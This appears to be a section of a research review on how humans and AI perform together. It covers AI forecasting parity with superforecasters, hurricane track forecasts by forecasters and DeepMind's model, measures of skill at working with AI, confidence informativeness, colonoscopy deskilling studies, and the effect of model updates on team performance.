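By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute runs this benchmark, which has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from regularly updated statistics, such as economic data and share prices, while market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

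A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall gave a p-value of 0.41. For the other leading systems, from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-value was between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are compatible with equal accuracy, but they don't rule out a real difference in either direction.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison, mainly because the human forecasts date from July 2024. The AI systems have answered newer questions, so the institute has to estimate statistically how the superforecasters would have done on them. The institute agrees that this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

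Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. It cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. The benchmark uses the median of many superforecasters' forecasts, which captures some of the benefit of a group but not the benefit of discussion and revision. The result is therefore evidence of parity with a group of experts working separately in 2024, and a superforecasting team working in its usual way might do better.

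A further objection is that the AI systems may be copying human forecasts. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A market price summarises the views of many human traders, so an AI that starts from the price is in effect part of a human-AI team and should be judged by whether it improves on the price. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system that relied heavily on market data did only about as well as the market.

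Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In its main example, they were certain of a rate cut in September 2025, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. One success is weak evidence. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improved the Brier score on that question by less than 0.01, and would have worsened it by 0.15 if there had been no cut.

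More recent human forecasts are available from FutureEval, a series of contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus between AI forecasting bots and ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals were ahead.

| Season | Bot team's score |
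|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In summer 2026 the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Their earlier large lead, which Good Judgment had cited as evidence that people were still better, had almost disappeared. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

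These results also show how much averaging depends on the quality of the members. The bot team, made up of the ten best bots, almost tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI has won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, for the first time. A month earlier, AIs held first place and five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. The winner of a large tournament is usually lucky as well as skilled, so FutureEval's direct comparison is better evidence about typical accuracy.

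De Neufville also notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. So a "human" score on a leaderboard may belong to a human-AI team, just as an "AI" score may include the opinions of human traders. If the professionals in FutureEval used AI, their near-tie with the bots would mean that human-AI teams did about as well as AI alone.

### Tests of a combined forecast

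The main results of ForecastBench and FutureEval include separate scores for people and AI, but none for the two combined. Nobody seems to have published a test that combines superforecasters or Metaculus professionals with the leading AI systems of 2026 and compares the combination with each alone.

FutureEval's organisers could test the average of human and AI forecasts without recruiting anybody, because they already have both for the same questions. If humans and AI had equal Brier scores, the average would have a lower (better) score than either, unless their forecasts were identical. The improvement would be D/4, where D is the mean squared difference between their forecasts. That would be 0.0025 if the forecasts typically differed by 10 percentage points, and 0.01 if they differed by 20.

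Such a gain might not be worth its cost. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. He thinks AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that researchers should test it on other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. People might have more to add on conditional questions like this one, but few of them ever get a clear answer, because only one of the possible election results happens.

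Among smaller tests of combined forecasts, the tournament on new ventures described earlier found no gain from pairing people with language models. Another experiment used prediction markets to forecast whether published scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Each trade moves the market price, which serves as the combined forecast. In April 2023, 97 researchers traded alongside software agents that had learned from 402 earlier replications. *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work.

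According to the review, hybrid markets matched or outperformed artificial ones. But the experiment covered only 30 findings, five in each of six fields, and only three fields also had a market without agents, so the full comparison depends on 15 findings. The agents were also simpler than today's language models, since they used 41 recorded features of each claim, such as its statistics and where it was published.

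### Official hurricane forecasts

In hurricane forecasting, a human-AI team already works under pressure and publishes its track record. The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast of each storm's position and wind speed every six hours, for up to five days ahead. Its forecasters consult many computer models, and in 2025 they began using AI models in real time, including one from Google DeepMind. After the season, the center compares every forecast with its best reconstruction of what the storm did.

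The table gives average errors for 2025 from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Each pair lists the official forecast's error first and DeepMind's second.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic position (nautical miles) | Eastern Pacific position | Atlantic wind (knots) | Eastern Pacific wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
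| 48 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 72 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 96 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 120 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

DeepMind's model usually predicted a storm's position more accurately than the forecasters who could see its forecasts. At three days, its position error was 18% smaller than theirs in the Atlantic and 14% smaller in the eastern Pacific. For wind speed, the official forecast was about as accurate as the model in the Atlantic and more accurate in the eastern Pacific. The differences at five days are uncertain because they come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them for the same storms.

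In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. This was not true of forecasts of storm position in 2025, according to the National Hurricane Center's own figures.

The errors suggest that forecasters gave the new model too little weight. Before 2025, one of their best guides was HCCA, a formula that combines several models according to their past performance and corrects their biases. The position error of the official forecasts was between HCCA's and DeepMind's at every interval from one to four days ahead in the Atlantic, and from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific. This would happen if forecasters started from their usual guidance and moved only part of the way towards DeepMind.

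Such caution was reasonable in the first season. DeepMind's model had no operational record, and Cangialosi and colleagues say that some AI models' forecasts did not always arrive in time. By 2026, forecasters had a year's results, but the gap remained. In *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (WPLG Local 10, 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports that DeepMind's position forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones at five days. His figures cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific for the season up to 6 September. On wind speed, DeepMind was level with the official forecast, and HCCA did best.

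These figures don't show what the forecasters would have predicted without AI, but their past record offers a rough comparison. Cangialosi and colleagues compare each season's errors with those of a simple rule based on climate records and the storm's current motion. This partly corrects for storms being easier to predict in some years. In the eastern Pacific, the official three-day position error was 24% of the rule's error in 2025, compared with 32% over the previous five years. In the Atlantic, it was 29%, compared with 30%. This is consistent with AI having helped, at least in the Pacific, but other models and observations may have improved too.

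If forecasters would have predicted storms' positions more accurately by copying DeepMind, they must contribute something other than more accurate positions, such as steadier forecasts. A computer model's predicted track can shift back and forth every few hours, which makes it hard for officials to plan an evacuation. Human forecasters prefer to change the official track gradually, and Lowry says the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to do so.

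Suppose a model moves its predicted landfall 100 miles east, and forecasters move the official track halfway towards the model's at each update. If the new prediction is right, the official track is still 50 miles off after the first update and 25 miles off after the second. If the model instead returns to its old track six hours later, the official track has moved only 50 miles in the wrong direction.

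DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest average error for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, but they were arguably less useful than the official ones. DeepMind's predicted track jumped around before settling further east, while the official track moved east more smoothly. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had found the right track sooner.

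However, a formula may be able to provide this steadiness without a person, by averaging DeepMind's last few forecasts or limiting how far the track moves at each update. To show that forecasters add something beyond such smoothing, researchers would have to compare the official forecast with a smoothed version of DeepMind's on both accuracy and steadiness.

Averaging all the available models would not be a good substitute. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that before Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October 2026, conventional models first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the right part of Florida from the start. An average would have put the storm too far west.

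Forecasters may also be better than models at recognising when a storm is about to strengthen suddenly. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts detected more episodes of rapid strengthening than the models, and had a better overall record once false alarms were counted. DeepMind's model was available for only part of that period, so this is mostly evidence that forecasters could improve on older models.

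Another reason to keep people involved, according to Hogsett, is that they turn many models' output into warnings the public can trust. Position and wind-speed errors don't measure this. A fair test would need to look at what people did with the forecasts, such as whether the right areas evacuated in time.

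## Skill at working with AI and how it changes with use

People can get very different results from the same AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, for example, found that radiologists differed widely in how often they accepted the same software's findings. A team's score therefore depends on the person as well as the tool, and perhaps on how well the two suit each other. The score can also go out of date, because people learn, lose practice and get new versions of the software.

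### Separate estimates of solo and collaborative ability

Riedl and Weidmann tried to separate these influences with item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who have answered different questions. Raw scores can mislead. Someone who gets two of three hard questions right alone, and seven of nine easy ones right with an AI, may have gained nothing from it. The model therefore gives each question a difficulty and each person two abilities, one for working alone (θ) and one for working with AI (κ):

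- Log-odds of a right answer alone = θ − β
- Log-odds of a right answer with AI = κ − (β + γ)

Here β is the question's difficulty for people working alone, and γ is the change in its difficulty when they have AI. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of being right, and log-odds of 1 mean 73%. Suppose a person's θ and a question's β are both 0.5, so she has a 50% chance alone. If her κ is 1.2 and γ is −0.3, her log-odds with AI are 1.2 − (0.5 − 0.3) = 1, and her chance is 73%. The difference κ − θ is her "boost". It reflects any right answers she simply copied, as well as her skill at asking questions and checking the replies.

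The data came from 667 people who each answered three multiple-choice questions alone and then nine with an AI. The original experimenters had randomly assigned each person to either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. On average, about 5 people answered each of the 396 questions alone, and about 15 answered it with an AI.

The choice of AI affected people's scores less than the AIs' own scores would suggest. GPT-4o alone scored 32 percentage points higher than Llama alone, but people working with GPT-4o scored only about six points higher than people working with Llama. The estimated gains depend somewhat on the analysis. An earlier version of the paper by Riedl and Weidmann estimated gains of 29 points for GPT-4o and 23 for Llama, compared with 24 and 16 in the current version.

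People also differed in how well they worked with AI, and their solo ability only partly predicted this. A model that gave each person separate solo and collaborative abilities predicted unseen answers clearly better than a model with one ability per person. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.34, so solo ability would leave 88% of the variation in collaborative ability unexplained.

That figure probably exaggerates how distinct the abilities are. Among participants who answered six questions alone, in two separate phases, the correlation between solo and collaborative ability was 0.64 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.79), which leaves 59% of the variance unexplained. But even their solo abilities in the two phases had a correlation of only 0.82 (0.61 to 0.98), and the two intervals overlap. The two-ability model still predicted better in this group, so there is good evidence for a separate skill,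 but its size is uncertain.

AI also narrowed the differences between people. The variance in ability fell from 1.39 when people worked alone to 0.58 when they worked with AI, which Riedl and Weidmann describe as closing 59% of the gap between the best and worst users. The standard deviation, a better measure of the gap between two people, fell by about 35%. Part of that drop occurred because the strongest participants were already close to a perfect score.

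An employer could not use these estimates to pick good collaborators. Each person answered only three questions alone, so the typical uncertainty about someone's solo ability (0.91) was larger than the standard deviation of ability across people (0.85), and Riedl and Weidmann therefore make no claims about individuals. They also can't say whether some people work especially well with a particular AI, because each participant used only one. Measuring that would require each person to work with several models.

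### Perspective-taking as a predictor

Riedl and Weidmann suspected that good collaborators have a stronger theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else knows and intends. Theory of mind predicts how well people work together in human teams. To measure it, they had a language model rate each user's prompts for signs that the user was considering what the AI knew and could do. For example, a user might supply a fact that she thinks the AI lacks.

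Users with higher theory-of-mind ratings did better with AI, while the link between the ratings and solo scores could have been due to chance. The difference between these two relationships was only just distinguishable from zero (0.65 on the log-odds scale, interval 0.02 to 1.26), though a narrower definition of theory of mind gave a clearer result. The ratings were also a weak predictor of the part of collaborative ability unrelated to solo ability, with a correlation of 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

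Individual users also tended to get better replies on questions where their prompts showed more perspective-taking than usual. A fixed trait such as experience with chatbots can't explain this. But a clear, detailed prompt may be rated high in perspective-taking and get a good reply even if the user never thought about what the AI knows. The researchers adjusted for the length, readability and spelling of prompts, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An experiment that trained some users in perspective-taking would be a better test.

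### Assumptions and resemblance to prediction

The model assumes that a person's ability and a question's difficulty add up, so nobody has a special advantage on particular questions. Riedl and Weidmann looked for people with unusually large gains on hard or easy questions and found no sign of them, although the test could have missed small differences. Everyone also worked alone before working with AI, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. An analysis that included extra solo answers and allowed for these effects suggested the main results slightly understate the benefit of AI.

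The tasks only partly resemble prediction. Each question had a known answer, and a user could often check the AI's reasoning step by step, whereas a forecaster can reason perfectly and still be wrong because the outcome is uncertain. Participants also chose an answer instead of giving a probability, so the study can't show whether AI made them better calibrated. The closest evidence from forecasting is the Polymarket pilot, in which the few people who reasoned back and forth with a model did best, but they had chosen to work that way rather than being assigned to it.

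### Metacognitive sensitivity

To use an AI's advice well, a person needs to know when it is likely to be wrong, and the AI's stated confidence can help. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual score, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Suppose an AI gives three right answers with confidence of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones with 70% and 50%. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, all except 60% against 70%, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence separates them no better than chance.

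Calibration is different from AUC, which measures how well an AI's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes. An AI that is right 66% of the time and always reports 66% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. One that reports 99% when it is right and 98% when it is wrong is badly calibrated but has an AUC of 1, so a user who learned this pattern could identify every mistake.

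Li and Steyvers (2025) show in *Beyond Accuracy* why a less accurate AI can be the better partner. A person might, for example, be right 55% of the time whether or not the AI is right.

- If an AI is right 66% of the time and its confidence is uninformative, she can do no better than follow it always and score 66%.
- If an AI is right 55% of the time and its confidence separates its answers perfectly, she can follow it on those 55% and use her own judgment on the other 45%. She then scores 55 + 0.45 × 55, or about 80%.

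The advantage depends on the person having something to contribute. If she knows nothing about the task, she should always follow the AI, so the more accurate AI is better.

Li and Steyvers tested this on 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and chose the most common of four colours. In each of 100 trials, participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, could revise their own answer, and then learned the correct one.

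| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People with the 55%-accurate AI did significantly better than people in each of the first three groups, and scored about 21 points above their own accuracy or the AI's, whichever was higher. They also did as well as people whose AI was 66% accurate with equally informative confidence. In theory the 66%-accurate AI should have led to slightly higher scores, but with 21 to 23 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

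Real AI systems offer less room for this trade-off. The simulated AI with an AUC of 0.99 had confidence ratings that almost perfectly separated its correct answers from its mistakes, and people learned what those ratings meant from immediate feedback. Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of language models on a reading test and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUC, so the more accurate models usually had more informative confidence too. There were exceptions, and an organisation choosing between two AIs of similar accuracy has good reason to compare their AUCs.

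### Learning and loss of skill

A one-session experiment without feedback on outcomes can miss how people learn when to trust an AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) report in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* that only three of the ten studies that gave feedback tracked how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. Where they could examine individual trials, they found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

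A short experiment can also miss harm that takes months to appear. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for such harm in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), a study of four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

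| | Before, without AI | After, without AI | After, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer. Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after, so there was no sign that endoscopists missed more of the most dangerous growths.

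If the fall reflects a loss of skill from using AI, a trial that compares the same doctors with and without the software could overstate its benefit, because their performance without it would already have worsened. After AI was introduced, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with it and 22.4% without it, but they had found them in 28.4% of patients before they had any AI.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the fall. The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists and perform 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI,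 suggests that the heavier workload may have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. Rates fell most at the centres where they had initially been highest, which would happen if those initial rates had been high partly by luck. In a published reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed it to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

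In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the finding as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that staff need when the software fails or misleads them.

A Norwegian trial from June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

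| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise from 31.9% to 39.5% was statistically significant. For the experienced group, the interval for the change after removal includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may disappear once people work without AI again. Smaller polyps, which they did not count, may also be easier to overlook.

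In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, endoscopists' unaided detection did not decline after they began using AI, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. But endoscopists may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in medicine only in the Polish study. Deskilling is plausible enough to monitor, but nobody has yet shown that it is common or lasting.

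### Model updates

A new version of the AI can change a team's results even if the person behaves as before. Riedl and Weidmann analysed the one-way advice in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues and found that people differed almost as much in how readily they followed the AI as in their own judgment. They therefore expect a person's accuracy with AI to change with the AI's error rate.

Suppose two people each get 75 of 100 cases right when working alone. With an AI's advice, one is trusting and follows 80% of the right advice that would correct her and 60% of the wrong advice that would mislead her. The other is cautious and follows 40% of such right advice and 10% of such wrong advice. An update then raises the number of cases the AI gets right from 70 to 90.

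| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI right | 15 | 20 |
| Only the human right | 20 | 5 |
| Both right | 55 | 70 |
| AI alone | 70 | 90 |
| Trusting user with AI | 75 | 88 |
| Cautious user with AI | 79 | 82.5 |

Before the update, the cautious user was the better collaborator and achieved complementarity, since her score of 79 with the AI was higher than both solo scores, 75 and 70. After the update, the trusting user was better, and neither user beat the AI alone. Anyone who chose between them using a certificate of skill at working with AI from before the update would have chosen the wrong person for the new version.

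An update can also lower the team's score without changing the AI's overall accuracy. In the running example, the best policy was to follow the AI on sharp images and the human on blurred ones, which scored 86. Suppose a new version still scores 80 but is now better on blurred images and worse on sharp ones. Among the 35 images on which the human and the AI disagree, it is right on 8 of the 10 blurred ones and 12 of the 25 sharp ones. A user who keeps following the old policy gets 12 of the sharp images and 2 of the blurred ones right. With the 60 easy cases, she scores 74, less than she would alone. In a 2019 paper that Riedl and Weidmann cite, Bansal and colleagues describe a trade-off between an update's performance and its compatibility with the team.

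Changes in an AI's confidence can also affect how well a team performs. Li and Steyvers's results suggest that an update raising the AI's accuracy from 55% to 66% could lower the team's score from about 78% to 67% if it also made the AI's confidence uninformative. A developer who reported only the AI's accuracy would describe this update as an improvement.

### Repeated measurement

An organisation has to keep measuring the human, the AI and the team to know whether the team still performs well. The invented scores below show why the team's score alone is not enough.

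| | At launch | A year later | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 75 | 70 | 70 |
| AI alone | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Team | 83 | 83 | 86 |

The team's score never falls, but the human has lost five points of unaided skill by the end of the first year. After the update, the AI would do better by itself.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with AI and without it separately, and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. Choosing the unaided cases at random would make the two sets comparable. If withholding the AI could harm patients, staff can read old scans without it instead, though they may take more care when they know they are being tested.

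An organisation can learn how people respond to wrong advice, without waiting years for outcomes, by seeding ordinary work with cases whose answers are already known. Estimating Team A's relative self-reliance of 0.60 to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 cases in which the human is right at first and the AI is wrong. Ordinary work would supply that many in about 610 cases. If the organisation selects cases that the AI gets wrong, about 120 are enough, because the human is right at first on three quarters of them. It should spread the seeded cases thinly, so that staff don't start to expect more errors than the AI normally makes. It should also include some cases that the AI gets right, to check for under-reliance. After an update, it must run the seeded cases through the new version, which may no longer make the same mistakes.

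To keep its AI-only baseline current, the organisation should run each new version of the AI on the same cases as the team, without showing it the human's answers, and record the version with every result. It can do this before staff start using the update. It can also estimate the team's new score from how staff used the old version, but that estimate is provisional because people may change how they use the AI once they notice it has changed.
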